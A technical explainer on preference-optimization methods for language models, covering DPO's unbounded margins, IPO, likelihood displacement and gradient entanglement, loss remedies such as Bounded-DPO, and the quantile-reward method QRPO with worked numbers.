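The DPO loss for a pair is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference. If 90% of judges prefer the chosen completion, the best margin is 2.2. At 99% it is 4.6, and at 100% no finite margin minimizes the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the KL restraint therefore weakens as preferences become more certain. If a completion always loses, the optimal policy gives it a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta.

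Few real preferences are unanimous, but a small sample can make them look unanimous. If 80% of all judges would prefer one completion, three randomly chosen judges will all prefer it about half the time. Many datasets contain only one judgment per pair, so every observed preference is 100%. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that, as a result, the global minima of the DPO loss on a finite dataset include policies that put nearly all their probability on completions that appear nowhere in the data. Training can bring the loss to zero by making the rejected completions vanishingly improbable compared with the chosen ones, and the loss does not depend on where the freed probability goes.

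RLHF has the same problem in principle, since a reward model trained on unanimous labels should also output infinite reward differences. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits the labels. The rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty works as intended. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

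The objection concerns the end point of training, and real runs stop well before it. The weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, so each further step widens the margin less. A policy also cannot fit every pair separately, because a change that widens one margin may narrow another. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit the overfitting. A larger beta also helps in a run of limited length. However, according to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), the large values of beta that DPO needs to avoid overfitting introduce a high bias, meaning that the policy stays near the reference model even where the data support a change.

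Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues changed the objective to keep the restraint effective without relying on early stopping. They showed that, under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds rise steeply near certainty, so going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, more than going from 50% to 90%. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), instead maximizes the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, and does not assume Bradley-Terry.

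The resulting loss uses the difference between the two log-ratios, $h$, before any multiplication by beta. A first version of the loss compares $h$ with $1/\beta$ when the chosen completion comes first in the pair, and with 0 when the order is reversed. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant and a scaling factor,

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left( h - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

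When beta is 0.1, the target for $h$ is 5. The example pair has an $h$ of 6, so IPO would reduce the gap between the two log-ratios, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the same loss in units of implicit reward, where the target margin is 0.5 for every beta and the example pair's margin is 0.6.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two possible completions, a reference model that gives each 50%, and judges who always prefer the first. DPO converges to 100% for the first completion at any beta. IPO gives it $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 51% at a beta of 10, 62% at 1 and 99.3% at 0.1. They also trained small policies over three options on a handful of sampled preferences. At every beta they tried, DPO drove the probability of an option that won every comparison to 100% and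 that of an option that never won to zero. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when beta was large. These policies had only three parameters, and the paper has no language model experiments, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how much harm it does in practice.

IPO can also let the policy move far from the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the squared loss with keeping the policy regularized toward the reference model, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the loss controls only the ratio between two completions, not the distance of either one from the reference model. If the log-ratios were -45 and -50, their difference would be 5 and the IPO loss with beta at 0.1 would be zero, although the policy would almost never produce either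 completion. The proof that IPO has a single correct solution assumes data covering every completion that the reference model can produce, and no real dataset comes close to that coverage.

Conservative DPO, a smaller change to DPO that Lambert lists, also makes the target finite. It assumes that judges mislabel a fixed share of the pairs and softens the loss accordingly. If that share is 10%, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, even when every label in the data agrees.

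### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first was a controlled test of how well DPO optimizes the RLHF objective. GPT-2-large was trained to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label the six possible preference pairs. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It outperformed PPO even when PPO used the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

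For summarization, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's. On news articles, which were not part of the preference training, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

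Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary and 47% when they did not, so the wording of its instructions could reverse the result. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 67% to 70% of these comparisons, and the humans agreed with each other on 65%.

The dialogue task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations and the language model Pythia-2.8B. For the reference model, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia on the chosen completions. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen completions in the test set. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

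The comparison with PPO was weakest here. A publicly available PPO model did not beat the untuned Pythia with any prompt or temperature tested, so the best-of-128 method served as a rough stand-in for PPO.

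## Why DPO can lower the probability of the preferred completion

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the worked pair, the chosen completion had a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one -4. Lowering both by 7 leaves the loss where it was:

| | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin, beta = 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | +2 | -4 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
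| Second policy | -5 | -11 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

The first policy is about seven times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen completion, and the second is about 150 times less likely, but both policies have the same DPO loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this problem "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

Real training runs often end up like the second policy. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They say it occurs when training reduces the loss but the average log-probability of the chosen completions ends lower than it began.

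Probabilities over all completions sum to 1, so when the chosen and rejected completions both lose probability, other completions must gain it. The amount is tiny, since the chosen completion started with a probability of $e^{-120}$. Any harm comes from the many similar completions that also become less probable, because the policy computes all of their probabilities with the same parameters. An update that makes one polite refusal less probable will usually make other polite refusals less probable too.

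Part of the fall occurs because, for completions drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. When developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen completions, they bring its distribution close to that of the completions, so almost any later change to the policy will lower the completions' average log-probability. But the match is never exact, and Razin and colleagues found subsets of UltraFeedback on which DPO made the chosen completions more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a similar argument whose conclusion, that DPO inevitably makes chosen completions less likely, is therefore too strong.

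### Overlapping gradients

An argument about averages cannot explain why some pairs lose probability and others gain it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, looked for the reason in the gradients of individual pairs. DPO pushes the chosen completion's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, but each push changes shared parameters and so moves both completions. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected completion. After one small step of gradient descent,

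$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times the weight of the pair. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. To this approximation, the chosen completion avoids a fall only if

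$$\langle g_w, g_l \rangle \le \|g_w\|^2$$

and the rejected completion avoids a rise only if $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle \le \|g_l\|^2$. Three sets of invented numbers show what can happen:

| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | $+2C$ | $-7C$ |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | $-C$ | $-4C$ |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | $+4C$ | $+C$ |

In every row, the margin grows, so the loss falls. The change in each completion's log-probability depends on the other completion's gradient, an effect Yuan and colleagues call "gradient entanglement". On a dataset of Reddit summaries, they saw both log-probabilities rise in a run with Mistral 7B and both fall in a run with Llama-3 8B.

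The chosen completion becomes less probable when the two gradients overlap strongly and the rejected one is longer, which Yuan and colleagues report is often the case. One likely reason the rejected gradient is longer is that improbable tokens have larger gradients, and training keeps making the rejected tokens less probable. If the gradients are equally long, both conditions hold however much they overlap, because an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its own length before the update.

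DPO is most likely to lower the probability of the preferred completion when the two completions share many tokens after the point where they differ. For example, if "It is Canberra." is preferred to "It is Sydney.", training makes the full stop more probable after "Canberra" and less probable after "Sydney", but the two contexts are so similar that each push affects both. If the full stop was less probable after "Sydney" before the update, the downward push is stronger, and the full stop loses probability in both completions. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for completions that differ in a single token, assuming that the shared ending is at least as probable in the preferred completion. The log-probability of the preferred completion falls further when the shared ending is longer.

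Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. DPO raised the chosen log-probability when the completions were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both completions continued with "sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The inequality was a less reliable predictor, because the measured gradients still satisfied it in the two runs where the chosen log-probability fell. They suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose. Their analysis is therefore more useful for ranking pairs by risk than for predicting whether the chosen completion in a given pair will lose probability.

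### Which completions gain

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and two single-token completions. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After one round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time and averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen probability | Notable gains |
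|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |

The second figure in each row is the lowest value reached during the run. The first row shows harmless displacement, which Razin and colleagues call "benign". They call displacement "catastrophic" when the probability moves to much worse completions, as when training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" makes it answer "Yes".

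In the GPT-2 experiment, DPO did not lower the preferred token's probability when each completion was a single token. Yuan and colleagues proved a matching theorem, but it covers only the case where just the network's last layer is trained. In full training, the hidden embedding also changes. This is the vector the network computes at each position just before it produces the logits. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", gradient descent moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" unembedding minus the "Never" unembedding. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding has a positive inner product with that direction.

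Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit along (1, -1) |
|---|---|---|
| No | (-1, 0) | -1 |
| Never | (-2, 1) | -3 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 |

The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (1, -1). This points toward agreement as well as away from emphasis, because "Never" is the more strongly negative word. "No" gains probability relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains relative to both. The numbers are invented, but Razin and colleagues derive the same rule for real models. The chosen token tends to lose more probability when the two unembeddings are closer together.

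The softmax adds another effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the "squeezing effect". Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training lowers the probability of the last one. Gradient descent on the logits lowers that token's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains ten percentage points, while the two in the middle lose about a third of their probability, even though the update targeted only the last token. The effect is strongest when the rejected output was already improbable, which is common in offline data.

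### Safety training that reduced refusals

For completions of many tokens, Razin and colleagues predict displacement from the hidden embeddings. They add up the embeddings at all positions of the chosen completion to get a vector $H_w$, do the same for the rejected completion to get $H_l$, and compute the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

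This score has the same form as the entanglement condition, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. A high score means that the model represents the two completions similarly. Computing the score takes only a forward pass over the data.

To test the score, they sorted UltraFeedback by CHES, took five subsets of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each. In every model tested, the chosen log-probabilities fell more on subsets with higher scores. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings predicted how much they fell.

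They then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests, using prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. Each model generated two completions per prompt, and a judge model labeled each one as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied, and a reward model chose the preferred completion when both refused or both complied. Because the models already refused most unsafe requests, both completions were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

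DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result. Most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, and some of the probability that the refusals lost went to compliance. Refusals also fell when the training used only pairs of two refusals, and when it used only pairs of two compliant completions.

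When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusals rose instead of falling. This filtering stopped working when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised them less than filtering did.

Discarding 85% of a dataset is a large loss, and two papers from 2026 argue against dropping similar pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that these pairs can still carry useful local information, even if a margin-based loss is the wrong way to extract it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and reports that its method, MixDPO, outperforms two earlier remedies for displacement with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. In the safety experiment, however, the similar pairs mostly recorded a reward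 model's choice between two refusals, so a developer who wants more refusals loses little by dropping them.

### Changing the loss

An early remedy was DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024 in a paper titled *Smaug*. They had noticed that DPO lowered the chosen log-probability when the two completions differed by only a few edits. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen completion becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. In the notation of Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, the margin becomes

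$$m - \lambda \max\big(0,\; -\beta\, \rho(y_w)\big)$$

where $\rho(y_w)$ is the chosen completion's log-ratio and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still approach zero if the rejected completion's probability does, as long as the chosen one keeps some probability. In a toy task of theirs, DPO-Positive kept the chosen probabilities from falling but hardly raised them.

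Others, including Meta for Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA for Nemotron, added the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen completions, as in Razin's comparison. The weight of this added loss is hard to set. With beta at 0.1, DPO gives the chosen log-probability a weight of 0.05 at the start of training. A supervised term with a coefficient of 1 has twenty times that weight, and unlike DPO's, its weight does not shrink as the margin grows. When Cho and colleagues used these settings to train a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the combined loss drove the chosen completions toward a probability of 100% and moved the model far from the reference model.

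Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected completion. It replaces the policy's probability for that completion with a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the policy's share, usually 0.5. Even if the policy never writes the rejected completion, the mixture keeps half of the reference model's probability, so the rejected log-ratio in the loss cannot go below $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. Further progress has to come from the chosen completion. The two policies from the start of this section now get different losses:

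| Loss, beta = 0.1 | Log-ratios +2 and -4 | Log-ratios -5 and -11 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DPO-Positive, penalty strength 5 | 0.44 | 2.04 |
| Bounded-DPO, policy's share 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Cho and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability of the chosen completion when the dataset has a single pair. The margin starts at zero and can never become negative if every step reduces the loss. The chosen log-ratio must then stay at or above the rejected term, which is at least -0.69, so the policy remains at least half as likely as the reference model to write the chosen completion. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises, so the limit is not guaranteed for that pair. Bounded-DPO also does not solve the problem of near-certain preferences, because the loss for a single pair is lowest when the chosen completion has a probability of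 100%.

The benchmark gains are small. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems:

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

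Bounded-DPO has the best score in every column, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points, which is larger than Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters.

A more thorough change is to give each completion its own target, so that the loss changes even when the probabilities of both completions fall together. In QRPO, Matrenok and colleagues do this by fitting each completion separately to the exact solution of the RLHF objective. *Reward Alignment Optimization* (Li, Leng and colleagues, ACL 2026) uses a reward model to set a target probability for each completion and trains the policy toward those targets on offline data. This method also has to avoid computing the partition function, and it does so by using a relation between the function's values for prompts that begin with the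 same text. Li and colleagues claim that the method prevents the fall in chosen probability and consistently outperforms existing direct methods on several base models.

### Lower probability, better answers

All of these remedies assume that a fall in the chosen completion's probability is worth preventing. Shi, Land and colleagues tested this assumption in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a third margin-based loss, using six settings for each. As training progressed, they tracked the log-probability of the better completions in a validation set. They also tracked the model's chance of beating GPT-3.5-Turbo, which a reward model estimated on 433 prompts.

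Higher log-probabilities did not reliably lead to more wins, and neither did larger gaps between the better and the worse completions. Very high values often went with worse answers. High log-probabilities helped the models recall facts, but slightly lower ones made their output more varied and improved their answers to new prompts. This makes sense for open-ended requests, which have many good answers, because a policy that lowers the probability of one wording may be spreading that probability over others that are just as good.

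Shi and colleagues name two signs that the fall has gone too far, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. One is a decline in their total probability, which means the policy is sampling unlikely tokens more often. The other is a decline in their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them. Entropy normally rises as the tokens of the better completion become less dominant, and it starts to fall once other tokens have become more probable than they are. The study uses a reward model to estimate wins, so the estimates may share that model's errors.

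The quality of the chosen completions appears to matter much more than their final probability. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to sort five completions per prompt into tiers from best to worst, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of tiers. These are the AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on UltraFeedback prompts. An AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the score is corrected for length. The score before DPO was 12.7.

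| Chosen | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen completion from low quality to the best available added 10.7 points. Keeping the best completion as the chosen one and changing only the rejected one changed the result by at most 2.9 points. Better chosen completions also widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected completions, so Pan and colleagues varied chosen quality and the gap separately. Better chosen completions added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen completions were identical.

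They also tried DPO with fixed chosen completions and rejected ones sampled from the current policy. The result was close to plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen completions (37.6 versus 35.8 on UltraFeedback prompts). This happens because the gradient of a policy's log-probability, averaged over its own completions, is zero. So while the margins are small and all pairs have similar weights, the downward pushes on the rejected completions nearly cancel out, leaving the upward pushes on the chosen ones.

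The theory in the same paper is less reliable on displacement. According to one theorem, DPO does not change the probability of a good completion that is absent from the data. But real networks share parameters between completions, so training on some can change the probability of others. When Razin and colleagues trained on "No" and "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose, even though "Yes" was not in the data.

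Good chosen completions don't fully prevent the problem either. In the refusal experiment, training was meant to encourage refusals, and the chosen completion was usually one. The models still became less safe because the rejected completion was usually a refusal too. When Razin and colleagues switched to human-labeled completions from a varied set of models, the chosen log-probabilities rose and refusals no longer declined.

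## How QRPO fits one completion at a time to a known target

QRPO gives each training completion its own target log-ratio and moves the policy toward it. The target comes from the exact solution that DPO also uses, but the partition function cancels only when two completions are compared, so it remains in QRPO's target.

### Why one completion needs the partition function

For a single completion, the exact solution can take the form

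$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x, y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

If developers could compute the right-hand side, they could train the policy by ordinary regression, minimizing the squared difference between the right-hand side and beta times the policy's log-ratio.

The reward is easy to obtain, but $Z(x)$ is hard to estimate. It is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's completions of the prompt, so one way to estimate it is to sample completions, score them and average $e^{r/\beta}$. The number of samples needed depends on how widely the rewards vary compared with $\beta$. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta$ is also 1, about 170 samples give $\log Z$ to within roughly 0.1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, each extra standard deviation of reward multiplies a completion's contribution by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.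 Most of the true average then comes from completions around ten standard deviations above the mean, and the reference model would produce one that good about once in $10^{23}$ attempts.

From the variance of the estimate, Matrenok and colleagues calculated that about $10^{40}$ samples per prompt would be required, though their formula gives $e^{100}$, which is nearer to $10^{43}$. Far fewer samples would be needed if the reward model's scores levelled off at the top, but developers do not know the shape of the upper tail of the scores in advance.

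### How REBEL avoids it

REBEL, which Gao and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the regression but applies it to pairs. Subtracting the equation for one completion from the equation for another removes $Z(x)$, as in DPO, and leaves a loss on the difference:

$$L_{\text{REBEL}} = \Big( r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - \beta\big[\rho(y_1) - \rho(y_2)\big] \Big)^2$$

where $\rho$ is the log-ratio. With beta at 0.1, rewards of 3 and 2 give a target difference of 10 between the log-ratios, while rewards of 3 and 2.9 give a target of 1. DPO and IPO would treat these two pairs alike, because a preference label does not record the size of the reward difference. (Gao and colleagues designed REBEL to run in rounds, with a new reference model each time. Matrenok and colleagues compare QRPO with the version that has one fixed reference model.)

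REBEL still uses only the difference between the two log-ratios, so lowering both by 7 leaves its loss unchanged, as in DPO. Matrenok and colleagues also object that a relative loss pushes one completion in a pair down even when both are better than what the policy currently writes, and pushes one up even when both are poor.

DRO, another method from 2024, keeps the regression on single completions and learns the partition function alongside the policy. This requires training a value function too, so DRO loses much of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

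### Replacing the reward with a rank

QRPO starts from the observation that $Z(x)$ depends on the completions only through their rewards. All completions with the same reward contribute the same exponential, so they can be grouped together:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{\,r/\beta}\big]$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of the rewards of the reference model's completions for the prompt $x$. The sum over texts, which was impossible to compute, is now an average over a single number, the reward. If we knew this distribution, we could calculate $Z(x)$ without sampling. But it varies from prompt to prompt, and assuming the wrong shape could introduce large errors.

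Matrenok and colleagues therefore replace the reward with one whose distribution they know in advance. The quantile reward of a completion is the share of the reference model's completions to the same prompt that score no higher:

$$R_q(x, y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big\{ r(x, y') \le r(x, y) \big\}$$

A completion that scores at least as high as 90% of the reference model's completions has a quantile reward of 0.9. The reference model's own completions have quantile rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that the original rewards are continuous, so that ties have no effect. The chance that a random completion falls in the bottom 30% is 30%, and the same holds for any other percentage. This is true for every prompt and every continuous reward. The partition function is then a simple integral:

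$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{\,t/\beta}\, dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

It depends on beta alone, so one number serves the whole dataset.

The best policy for the quantile reward, however, is generally not the best policy for the original reward. If the reference model's best answer to a prompt is far better than its second best, the two can still have almost the same rank, and QRPO will then give them almost the same target. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward distribution may not suit every task, and they show how to change it by applying a function $f$ to the rank. The partition function $Z$ is then the integral of $e^{f(t)/\beta}$ from 0 to 1. If $f$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, for example, the rewards become normally distributed again and $Z$ is exactly $e^{1/(2\beta^2)}$. With beta at 0.1 this is $e^{50}$, the quantity that sampling could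 not estimate. But a completion that outscores every sampled reference completion has an estimated rank of 1, which this function would turn into an infinite reward.

Ranks also make it easier to reuse a beta with a different reward, because multiplying all rewards by 100 does not change their ranks. In REBEL, the same change would require a beta 100 times as large. When Matrenok and colleagues moved from chat to coding, they raised REBEL's betas by a factor of 100, of which a factor of 10 was to account for larger reward differences.

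### The loss and the algorithm

Putting the quantile reward and its partition function into the regression gives the QRPO loss for one completion:

$$L_{\text{QRPO}} = \Big( R_q(x, y) - \beta \log Z_q - \beta\, \rho(y) \Big)^2$$

For small beta, $\beta \log Z_q$ is almost exactly $1 + \beta \log \beta$. The published code uses this simpler form, which also avoids an overflow, because $e^{1/\beta}$ is too large for a 32-bit float once beta falls below about 0.011.

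The offline version of the algorithm does most of its extra work before training:

1. Score every training completion with the reward function, and compute its log-probability under the reference model.
2. For every prompt, sample $n$ completions from the reference model and score them too. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 in their main experiments.
3. During training, estimate each training completion's quantile reward as the share of those $n$ scores that are no higher than its own.
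4. Compute the policy's log-ratio for the completion, and take a gradient step on the squared loss.

Training needs only the scores of the reference completions, although developers can reuse the completions themselves as training data. Matrenok and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens, because the ranks are defined over the reference model's full distribution. In early experiments, narrower sampling gave less varied rewards and worse results.

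QRPO needs a reward function, or at least a judge that can rank a training completion among the reference completions. A ranking is enough because the estimate in step 3 uses only the order of the scores. The judge can be a reward model, a set of unit tests or another language model. A dataset of preference pairs is not enough on its own, because QRPO has to evaluate newly sampled text and the dataset only records past human choices.

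### The targets at a beta of 0.1

With beta at 0.1, $Z_q$ is about 2,203 and its logarithm is 7.70. The target log-ratio of a completion is its quantile reward divided by beta, minus 7.70:

| Quantile reward | Target log-ratio | Policy's probability compared with the reference model's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2.30 | 10 times as high |
| 0.9 | +1.30 | 3.7 times as high |
| 0.77 | 0 | the same |
| 0.5 | -2.70 | one fifteenth |
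| 0.25 | -5.20 | 1/180 |
| 0 | -7.70 | 1/2,200 |

When training starts from the reference model, all log-ratios are zero, so the loss initially pushes a completion up only if its quantile reward exceeds 0.77. An average completion loses most of its probability, because the best completions can gain only what the others lose. If the policy reached every target, its completions would on average rank above about 90% of the reference model's.

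The target also limits how far training moves a completion's log-ratio. The coefficient on the completion's gradient changes sign if the log-ratio passes the target, whereas the weight on a pair in DPO never changes sign.

A smaller beta makes the targets much more extreme. The threshold for an upward push rises to 0.95 at a beta of 0.01 and to 0.99 at 0.001. Probability can increase by a factor of at most about $1/\beta$, so at a beta of 0.001 the best completions can become about 1,000 times as probable.

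### The link to best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ completions. A completion with quantile reward $q$ is kept if the other $N - 1$ all score lower, which happens with probability $q^{N-1}$. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each completion by $N q^{N-1}$. The same policy is the exact solution of the RLHF objective when the reward is $\log q$ and $N = 1/\beta + 1$.

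QRPO uses $q$ where best-of-n uses $\log q$, but the two differ by almost exactly a constant when $q$ is close to 1, so both policies treat good completions in nearly the same way. With beta at 0.1, QRPO is comparable to best-of-11. QRPO makes a completion at quantile 1 ten times as probable and one at quantile 0.9 about 3.7 times as probable, while the best-of-11 factors are 11 and about 3.8. The policies differ more for mediocre completions. At the median, QRPO reduces a completion's probability to one fifteenth of its original value, and best-of-11 reduces it to about one ninetieth.

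Matrenok and colleagues prove that, as beta approaches zero, many other increasing functions of the rank lead to the same optimal policy once beta is rescaled. The choice of function still matters in practice because training does not reach the optimum. In their preliminary experiments, $\log q$ worked slightly worse than $q$.

With best-of-N, the model has to write $N$ answers to every question to deliver one. QRPO is meant to build a similar improvement into the policy, which then needs to write only one answer.

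### Ties and small samples

The formula for $Z_q$ assumes continuous rewards, so it fails when the reward has only a few possible values. Suppose the reference model solves a mathematics problem 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer then has a quantile reward of 1, and a wrong one has 0.7. With beta at 0.1, the formula would set a target of +2.30 for correct answers, making them ten times as probable as under the reference model. No policy can reach that target, because correct answers would need a total probability of 300%.

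For such rewards, Matrenok and colleagues estimate the probability of each reward value by counting the reference completions and compute $Z$ from those counts. In the example this gives

$$Z = 0.3\,e^{10} + 0.7\,e^{7} \approx 7{,}376$$

The targets become +1.09 for correct answers and -1.91 for wrong ones, and the total probability of a correct answer would rise from 30% to 90%. The QRPO paper recommends this version when the reward has fewer than about ten possible values, but does not test it.

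The QRPO coding experiment used the share of test cases a program passed as the reward and treated it as continuous. Ties can still occur, especially at zero. If all 20 reference solutions to a hard problem fail every test, each scores no lower than the other 19, so each has a quantile reward of 1. The continuous formula then raises the probability of all 20 failing programs. The counting version would give them all a target of zero, which would leave their probabilities unchanged.

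Small samples cause a different error, which is random noise in the estimated quantile reward. For a completion whose true quantile is $q$, an estimate from $n$ reference completions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. At the median, this is 0.16 with ten samples and 0.5 with one. With a beta of 0.1, an error of 0.16 shifts the target log-ratio by 1.6.

This noise is less harmful than its size suggests, because the estimate is correct on average and minimizing a squared error moves a prediction toward the average of its noisy targets. Errors on different prompts can therefore cancel out. With only one reference completion, the quantile reward is 1 if the training completion scores at least as high as the reference and 0 if it scores lower. The target is still finite, whereas in DPO a pair with a single judgment has no finite optimal margin.

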